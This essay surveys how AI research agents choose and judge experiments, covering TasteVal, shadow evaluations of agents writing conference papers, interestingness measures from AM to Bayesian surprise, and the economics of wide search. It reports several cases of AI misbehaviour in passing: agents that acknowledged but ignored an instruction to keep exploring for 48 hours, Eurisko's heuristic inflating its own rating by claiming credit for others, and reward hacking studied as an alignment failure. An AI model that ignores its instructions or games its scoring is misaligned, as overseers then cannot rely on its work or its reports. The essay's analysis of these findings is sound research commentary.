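The transcripts show weaknesses that are not visible in the multipliers. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The researcher in the Zulu project made this check when she used two of her runs to repeat a comparison.

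Skipping the check is risky because researchers tend to keep the best result. If ten changes have no effect and their scores vary randomly, the best of the ten will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. A researcher who builds on that change then bases later runs on an improvement that doesn't exist. TasteVal probably understates the harm, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed its tasks to have low-noise scoring.

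The experts also stopped more experiments early, cancelling about 11% of those they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5, 3% for Fable 5.1 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. The experts usually tested one change at a time, which makes it easier to see what caused a result and to drop an idea that isn't working. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and cancelled mostly because of bugs. A higher cancellation rate isn't better in itself, though, since a researcher who chooses better experiments has less reason to cancel them.

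Some of these habits may be easy to change. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. With this requirement, it often wrote numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement, and the runs cost 53% more.

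### Is this only optimization?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected to tests of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, before TasteVal appeared. Most evaluations of automated AI research test whether agents can improve a fixed metric. Kirgis and colleagues argue that improving a metric step by step doesn't show that an agent can choose a set of hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that it should start over.

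Jaffe and Sherburn partly concede this. They say that the strongest solutions to their tasks contained no novel ideas, and that the tasks lack some of the complications most important to frontier research. Their main reply is an experiment on four of the tasks. They removed the validation data, the scores and the scoring program, and told the model only that a hidden score existed.

Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, or 49% of its original value, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, or 40%. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the metric while they worked and might have lost as much without it.

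Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of experimental taste, and the newer model seems to have done it better here. But both models knew their task and knew that a single score would decide the result, and many research questions are less clearly defined than that.

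Another reply is that AI research may mostly need optimization. Anthropic suggests this when it describes progress as mainly scaling things up and fixing what breaks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that agents could speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this would lead to explosive progress. The paper makes the more cautious claim that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

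### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written them to review the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

The first question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

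For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional compute credits and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, software that lets a model work as an agent, and could start subagents and request AI reviews of its drafts. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the initial hypotheses resembled their own, so the failure came from what the agents did after that.

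Kirgis and colleagues found from the logs that the agents went wrong by giving up their best ideas too early. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The alarm agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never revised its approach again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both relied on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, giving up early left them with their weakest ones.

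A short calculation shows why a small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Let b be the chance that the idea works, π the chance that the test detects the effect if it does, and α the chance of a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that the idea works is

b(1 − π) / (b(1 − π) + (1 − b)(1 − α)).

Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a negative result lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true only to 24%. If the test has a 90% chance of detecting one, a negative result lowers it to about 4%. The agents treated negative results from weak tests as if they came from strong tests.

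The alarm agent went further and argued that no signal from inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He said that in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work, so its mistake was to generalize from them.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the model that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. One problem was that the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. These reviews aren't strong evidence that AI can recognize good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about them.

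Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions and resources. They spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

Some of the two agents' scientific conduct was good. The personality agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the results overturned the agent's own main claim. When a result on a second model seemed to reverse the alarm agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look better.

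### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how they read the logs. Their coauthors disagree about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning, or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

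The setup may have contributed too. A fault in OpenClaw forced the alarm agent to restart 14 times and the personality agent five times, and the agents lost some of their working memory with each restart. A reader of the AI as Normal Technology article made the broader point in a comment that planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop depend on this software as well as the model. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed to answer the question.

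To check whether the agent software affected the result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, Codex. This agent found a real dataset, an improvement on the artificial data that the first agent had mostly used. But it spent nearly all its money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a solution, and the money ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. A fault in one piece of agent software is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although a better setup might still help.

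### Why agents win in one setting and fail in the other

Differences between the models explain little of the contrast, since Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, came close to the best experts in TasteVal. A similar contrast appears in Anthropic's own work. Anthropic gave a team of agents the problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and measured how much of the gap between a minimum and a maximum score they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

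In both successful cases, the agent could find out after each experiment whether it was making progress. In the shadow evaluations, it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer and whether a test was fair. Jaffe and Sherburn's hidden-metric test suggests that removing the score accounts for some of the difference. But Opus 5.0 kept about half of its multiplier with the score hidden, so other features of the tasks must matter as well.

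One difference between a TasteVal run and a research paper is how much damage a mistake does. A TasteVal run can contain twenty useless experiments and still do well, because only the selected submission counts and each small improvement adds to the result. A paper needs a new contribution and a coherent argument. Small improvements don't add up to a new contribution, and a single unjustified conclusion can ruin the paper.

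TasteVal also requires its researchers to use their entire computing budget, so a model that would otherwise give up has to think of another experiment, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations could finish early and did. But persistence alone isn't enough. The Codex setup restarted GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it stopped with budget remaining, and the model's paper still had the same faults.

TasteVal also compared the models with experts who worked on an unfamiliar problem with the same 40 hours of computing. The shadow evaluations had no human competitors and measured the models' work against the standard of a leading conference, while the original authors had spent months on their papers. A good researcher with six days and the same budget might also have been rejected. The logs are therefore more informative than the scores, because they show a promising method being abandoned after five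 hours with most of the week left, a decision a competent researcher probably would not make.

In both settings, models misjudged how much a single result proves. In TasteVal, they rarely checked whether an improvement was just noise, though this does little harm when scoring is precise. In the shadow evaluations, they abandoned ideas after tests too weak to show whether the ideas worked, and the later experiments couldn't make up for it. Telling agents to repeat runs or explore for longer is easy, but it may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues had seen their agents commit too early in trial runs, so they told them to spend 48 hours exploring unless a reviewing subagent judged that they had done enough. The agents acknowledged this rule but didn't follow it.

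## Measures of interestingness and novelty

In the tests of steering, people always supplied a score or at least a question. A program that chooses its own questions needs another way to judge which are worth exploring. It could ask people, but they are slow and often disagree. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to develop measures of interestingness that a program can compute itself.

### AM and Eurisko

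Douglas Lenat's AM, short for Automated Mathematician, appeared in 1976. It started with basic concepts about sets and no problem to solve. It stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, altered these programs to make new concepts, and looked for examples and patterns. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided it. AM used some to propose what to try next and others to rate how useful and interesting the results were.

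One of AM's rules was to look at the extreme cases of a function. AM applied this rule to the divisors of a number, looked at numbers with very few divisors, and arrived at the primes. It also rediscovered multiplication and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but then it stopped making discoveries. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM apparently couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so it had to explore numbers with rules meant for sets.

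Researchers still had to work out how much of AM's mathematics Lenat had built in. Lenat and Brown attributed part of AM's success to Lisp, because small changes to short Lisp programs often produced real mathematical concepts. For example, if you delete the element comparison from a Lisp program that tests whether two lists are equal, the program instead tests whether they have the same length, which amounts to equality of numbers. Lenat also supplied the interpretation of the programs as mathematics. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published account of AM didn't match the program itself.

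AM's successor, Eurisko, could also alter its own heuristics. Lenat presents this in *EURISKO* as a response to AM's failure. In 1981 he won a national wargame tournament with fleets that he and Eurisko had designed, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win. One of Eurisko's heuristics earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable heuristics.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM's promise "was not borne out", since no automated super-mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich granted that AM had shown interesting and novel behavior, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether AM's results were due mostly to its rules of interestingness or to the choice of Lisp.

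### Compression and distance

Other researchers looked for a single formula to replace hundreds of rules. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that data are interesting while a learner is getting better at compressing them. If C(old) is the number of bits the learner needs to store its data before it learns something, and C(new) is the number it needs afterwards, then

reward = C(old) − C(new).

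Suppose a set of measurements takes 8,000 bits to store. The learner finds an equation that takes 200 bits to write down and leaves 5,000 bits of deviations, so its reward for compression progress is 8,000 − 5,200 = 2,800. More data of the same kind then add almost no reward. Random noise gives none, because no rule can shorten its description. By contrast, an agent rewarded for prediction errors would watch television static forever. Compression progress avoids this only if the bit count includes the learner's model, since otherwise memorizing 8,000 random bits would count as saving 8,000 bits.

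But a pattern can save many bits without mattering to anyone. A learner could collect rewards indefinitely by finding the simple regularity in one bus timetable after another. It would get no reward for working on a difficult problem until it started to make progress.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards results for being different from earlier ones. If d₁ to dₖ are the distances from a result x to its k nearest predecessors, then

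novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

With k = 3 and distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the novelty is 0.8. The method works well for steering a simulated robot through a maze. A robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit can get stuck in a dead end next to it, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually leaves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) points out that rewarding every new state suits a maze but not mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. A maze also has a limited number of places, whereas a program can produce new sums forever. Noise is also a problem, because an experiment that returns random numbers gives a different result every time.

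### Surprise as a change in belief

Bayesian surprise measures how much evidence changes an observer's beliefs. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use a language model as the observer. Their system receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it. It also asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true before showing it the result, and n times afterwards. If k answers are "true" before and j are "true" after, the beliefs are

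prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + j, 1 + 2n − k − j).

Beta(a, b) is a distribution over probabilities with an average of a/(a + b). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln(posterior(θ) / prior(θ)) dθ

It counts only if the average belief moves from one side of 50% to the other, or to or from exactly 50%.

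Suppose six of eight answers are "true" before the test and one of eight is "true" after it. The prior is Beta(7, 3), with an average of 0.70, and the posterior is Beta(8, 10), with an average of 0.44. The surprise is about 1.53, and it counts. Now suppose all eight answers are "true" before the test and one is "true" after it. The average falls from 0.90 to only 0.56, so the surprise doesn't count, although the model's answers have almost completely reversed. Because the formula pools the earlier answers with the later ones, the model's firmest beliefs are the hardest to overturn, and a discovery may matter most when it overturns one of them.

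AutoDiscovery arranges hypotheses in a tree and spends more tests on branches that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more hypotheses that counted as surprising for the model than other search methods did. People with graduate degrees in technical subjects also found 67% of these hypotheses surprising. When the reward was instead the model's own rating of how interesting a hypothesis was, that share was 15%.

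However, those people did not find the surprising hypotheses any more interesting or useful. Whichever of four rewards had guided the search, their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. But the ratings would also look like this if surprise had little to do with importance.

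### Repeated surprises and mistaken ones

AutoDiscovery tests each hypothesis against the model's original beliefs, even after earlier tests have made the answer predictable, so it can count essentially the same finding as a surprise many times. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, tried to fix this by showing the model the most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. They count a change of at least 0.3 as a surprise. A test that raises the model's belief from 0.40 to 0.80 would qualify, but not if earlier findings had already raised the belief to 0.65, because the remaining change would be only 0.15.

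In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the average number of surprises from 85 to 53. Experts in neuroscience and social science agreed that the problem was real, judging that earlier findings would have been informative about 25–30% of the surprising hypotheses they checked.

Putting the corrected surprise into the reward barely changed how many real surprises the search found. Agarwal and colleagues also had to change how it picked hypotheses. They removed duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had already made the model reconsider, and preferred those farthest from earlier ones. Together, these changes produced about 31% more surprises by the corrected measure, but only 13% more than the original search with duplicates removed, so removing duplicates accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

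Distance alone would not have been enough, because a hypothesis and its negation can both be far from everything else. Suppose the system has already tested the hypothesis from the earlier example, which had a novelty of 0.8. Its negation might be 0.05 away from it and 0.7 and 0.8 away from the next two nearest hypotheses. The negation would still have a novelty of 0.52, although the first test already answered the question.

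Mistakes can also produce surprises, since a buggy analysis can easily contradict a correct belief. Annotators approved 98% of the AutoDiscovery implementations they checked, but all of these came from one dataset. If 2% of 200 analyses are wrong and all four errors look surprising, they would make up about 5% of 85 surprises. In a field where only eight results counted as surprising, the same four errors would make up half.

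An independent comparison found no advantage from using surprise. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) gave several systems 40 datasets with no questions to answer and had a language model score the claims they produced. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 (9.3%) scored at least 4 out of 5 for both evidence and value, compared with 47 of 381 (12.3%) from a plain coding agent. But each system could run code only 40 times per dataset, so AutoDiscovery's tree search had little chance to learn which branches were promising. Their own system keeps a written record of competing explanations and gaps in the evidence, and 24.5% of its claims met this standard, compared with 13.0% when the record was removed.

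### Asking a language model what is interesting

Lehman and Stanley later helped develop a different approach to the problem of endless trivial variety. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that language models have learned people's sense of what is interesting from human text. Their method trains an agent on tasks that a language model rates as interesting and at which the agent is improving. In simulated worlds, these agents learned more than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by improvement alone. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extend the idea to tasks that a model invents and writes as code. A model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and assesses whether it is new in an interesting way.

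This makes exploration depend on human text, as with the judge models trained on citations, though without explicit verdicts. A model's ratings may favor what people have already written about with enthusiasm. Bayesian surprise also depends on human text when a language model is the observer, but the text supplies the beliefs, and the search looks for data that contradict them. The results can therefore go against the literature, although the model still has to generate the hypotheses.

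There is little evidence that guiding a search by a model's ratings leads to more important hypotheses. In the AutoDiscovery study, doing so made almost no difference to how interesting people found the hypotheses.

### Measures learned from mathematics

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interestingness instead of writing one or asking a model to judge. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions, combines them into new concepts and conjectures, and uses an automatic prover to check the conjectures. A short program rates each new concept, and the system uses the ratings to choose what to develop next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best rating programs, and the environment tests the new versions. A rating program's score is the number of concepts and statements from a human-made list that the system rediscovers in a 60-second run. The number theory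 list has 180 entries from a textbook, and the list for a 27-element number system called a finite field has 67.

The table shows the average number rediscovered. The hand-written rule is the best of several from an older system called HR. The rule scores a concept as one divided by the number of steps needed to build it, so a concept built in four steps scores 0.25.

| Measure | Number theory from zero and counting | Number theory from arithmetic | Finite field |
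|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written rule | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o's programs, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o's programs, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs with reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Starting from arithmetic, the evolved measures rediscovered more than twice as many entries as any other measure. On average, the programs that GPT-4o wrote without this feedback did only slightly better than random choice. A language model may recognize an interesting concept without being able to write a good formula for interestingness.

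However, the evolved measures had an advantage because Tsoukalas and colleagues selected and tested them on the same lists. It is unclear whether the measures would pick out good concepts that aren't in a textbook. They also gave equality too high a score, which led to many redundant or empty statements. HR's novelty rule did about as well as random choice, but the formula printed in the paper gives higher scores to concepts that share their examples with many other concepts. If the experiment used that formula, it wasn't a fair test of novelty.

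Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared such measures with mathematicians' choices. One test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark the main results in each file. The ratio of proof length to statement length, a popular measure in automated mathematics, ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted combination of features of the statement and proof reached 78%, a language model given only the statement reached 76%, and the two together reached 81%. The weighted combination gave higher scores to theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements and build on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields.

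Neither method seems to rely on remembering famous papers, because both were better at picking out the results that authors state in their introductions when the papers appeared after the models' release. But the language model had an advantage on curated lists of theorems, even when the features came from the same text it had read. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of the established canon.

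Gangloff's measures were much worse at two decisions that an explorer would often face. One is choosing between close variants of a theorem. After Gangloff removed features that gave away the answer, the combination picked the theorem mathematicians had singled out in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. The other is judging a new definition. Main definitions ranked above others 61% of the time using features available at the time, 55% using the language model, and 68% using data on how the definition was later used.

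A definition's importance depends partly on how people later use it, and Gangloff found that its form didn't predict that use. He suggests that an explorer keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. This would remove the need for human judgments, but only if the explorer's theory is worth building. Equality was useful early in FERMAT's runs, but overrating it still filled the theory with empty statements.

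## Searching widely instead of choosing well

An explorer that keeps every new definition and waits to see which ones prove useful is searching instead of judging. If AI agents can carry out an idea for a few dollars, a lab could do the same with all of its ideas, trying each one and keeping what works, and nobody would need the taste to choose beforehand. Anthropic comes close to this view when it writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly.

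### What more candidates are worth

In best-of-N selection, a lab generates N candidates and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Suppose the candidates' true values and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of σ for the values and a correlation of ρ between the two. As in Bansal and colleagues' calculation for predicted results, the judge then captures a fraction ρ of the gain from the best candidate. If m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, then

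gain = ρ × σ × m(N).

The table shows the gain in units of σ.

| Candidates | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.85 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the gain from about 0.75 to 1.16. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises the gain to 1.50 with only 100 candidates. Matching that gain with a correlation of 0.3 would take about two million candidates.

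The case for search rests on the last column, where an experiment measures each candidate's value instead of a judge. But if every experiment is expensive, the lab can't test many candidates, and even poor taste can replace most of the experiments it would otherwise need. Suppose the lab has 10,000 ideas and can run only 100 experiments. If it picks the 100 at random, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If they are picked by a judge whose scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the ideas' actual value, the best will be about 3.2 above average. Matching that with random picks would take almost 900 experiments.

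Wide search and good judgment are both worth more when the value of ideas is heavy-tailed. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physics papers, the logarithm of citations has a variance of 1.14. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with that logarithm, its top choice from 100 papers has about 2.1 times the average number of citations, and its top choice from 10,000 has 3.3 times the average. With a correlation of 0.6, the top choice from just 100 papers has 4.2 times the average. In a more extreme distribution, where the share of ideas worth more than v falls as 1/v², the best of 10,000 ideas is worth ten times as much as the best of 100. A lab gets that benefit only if it recognizes the best idea, and the NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers.

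### Problems that come with a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses. On a set of about 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in roughly three-quarters of cases and improved on it in a fifth. People chose the problems, and a computer could check every candidate solution.

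Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with a weak model supervising a strong one, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, applied search to AI research itself. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(method's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

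If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% in five days, compared with 23% for the two researchers. Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. Training runs took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

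The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers spent their week tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring on the test data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. The better one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on a production model, the score improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that a better way of reading the model's preferences would have helped, but they didn't test one.

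Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" if only the final results count. But the agents also used judgment during the search. In early trials, they did much worse when they had to work from a large pool of ideas written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed, and agents with more freedom would have dropped them after the first bad results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also argue against evolutionary search that looks only at scores, because it may abandon a good direction after one badly configured run, whereas an agent can read the training log and fix the fault. These observations, which come from development runs rather than a full experiment, suggest that the agents still relied on experimental taste, but used their own instead of people's.

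### The value of a good starting idea

A second Anthropic experiment tested whether agents benefit from starting with an experienced researcher's idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An automatic evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on three to five benchmarks, and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

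The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on every problem, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would overstate its method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

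The test of starting ideas is fairer. The agents began 30 runs with one of the human ideas and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on such problems.

That conclusion probably depends on the agents being able to make many attempts. Agents in both groups had read the same survey of published methods, and those with a human idea could drop it after a fair try. The first attempt has little influence on the result after 150 attempts, but it would matter far more in a project that could make only three. People still chose the problems and benchmarks, and that choice had a large effect, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalize.

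### Fixed budgets and open-ended spending

In mathematics, a program can check a proof with near certainty, so the cost of search is easier to measure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 open problems on his website. An AI system has a budget of $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The budget also has to cover translating the argument into Lean, which can take more work than finding it.

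Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that only one of five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, and its attempts at the whole set cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five problems and the cost to over $220,000. The cost per solution therefore rose from about $10,000 for the first two to about $67,000 for the other three.

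Most of the extra attempts were at problems that Astra never solved. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost less than $1,600 in total. Identifying those five beforehand would have saved nearly all the money, even allowing for several failed attempts. Better problem selection would have helped Epoch AI a lot, even though it had a reliable test and an agent that needed no human help.

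Some of the other problems were solvable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. AI companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried or how much they spent, so it is hard to know what such results cost. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not."

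Large groups of agents working together may do better than agents making separate attempts. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes 10,000 OpenAI agents solving a famous mathematical problem together in a few days. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that parallel agents add speed, but argues that they add much less ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he considers most informative, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings no larger a gain than the last. Best-of-N selection also has shrinking returns. With a perfect test, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.97 standard deviations, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61. This limit applies to independent guesses, so agents that divide up a problem and build on each other's work could escape it.

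### Agents that choose the same projects

The best-of-N formula also assumes that the candidates are independent. If they all use much the same approach, they succeed or fail together. Let r be the correlation between the values of any two candidates. Selection can then use only the part of the variation that differs between them, and

gain = ρ × σ × √(1 − r) × m(N).

With a perfect test and a correlation between candidates of r = 0.75, the best of 10,000 candidates is only 1.93 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 independent candidates.

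*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports how 120 frontier agents chose projects in AI safety. Their choices were as concentrated as an even split over about 60 projects. If each of 120 agents picked one of 60 projects at random, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would share a project.

Simple instructions reduced the crowding considerably. Each agent divided the field into five to ten options, weighted each by how promising it was, and picked one with a real random number generator. It repeated this within the chosen option until it had a concrete project. This spread the choices as if the agents had about 890 projects to choose from, which would leave about eight pairs of agents with the same project. Listing the options and then taking the favourite had no clear effect, so the improvement came from the random draw. But a draw sometimes assigns an agent a project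 it considers worse, and Fantl and his colleagues couldn't measure how much is lost this way. The method also works only if agents follow it, and when they found only the study recommending it, one in 28 did.

People who share a prediction can crowd together for the same reason. New Things Under the Sun's *Prediction Technologies and Innovation* describes an experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues in which participants chose among five options with unknown payoffs, then chose again after seeing what everyone had found. When they knew beforehand that one option was fairly good, many picked it, and the group found the best option less often. Thousands of agents using the same judge model could have the same problem, even if its advice was good for each agent alone.

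The evidence on whether variety improves results is mixed. In the April experiment, agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches. Agents that each started from a different, loosely described direction made faster progress and reached a higher score. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) found that agents with more varied first ideas won more medals in old machine-learning competitions. Better models may simply have more varied ideas, so the researchers also told some agents to propose similar ones. The share of attempts that won medals fell by 6.9 percentage points with one kind of agent software and 8.4 with another. The new instructions also dropped a request to try both simple and advanced ideas, which may explain some of the decline.

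In the August experiment, however, variety had no clear relation to performance. The agents' scores rose while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Perhaps the literature already pointed to a good approach, and refining it was more useful than looking for another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried accepting only methods that a judge model rated as novel. Benchmark scores were as good or better, but in separate audits the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

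A search can also try fewer ideas than its number of attempts suggests. In *IdeaTaste*, larger populations of proposals added little. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which Claude had to make 20 submissions, and the last 13 differed only in their random seeds.

### When search is enough

Suppose a candidate costs c to test, succeeds with probability p and is worth v if it does. Random search pays if

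p × v > c,

and each success costs c/p on average. Five agents working for 48 hours at the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report would cost $960, or about $6.40 for each of 150 methods, not counting the chips. The experts who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent over 100 hours on each one. At $150 an hour, which is what Chen, Wen and Kirchner pay their researchers, an idea would cost at least $15,000.

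If one idea in a hundred works, each success costs $640 at the agents' price and $1.5 million at the experts'. Better taste that raises the success rate to 5% saves about $500 per success with agents and $1.2 million with experts. Search can therefore replace much of the judgment about which approach to try when a test costs a few dollars, but not when a test takes weeks of skilled work or a large training run.

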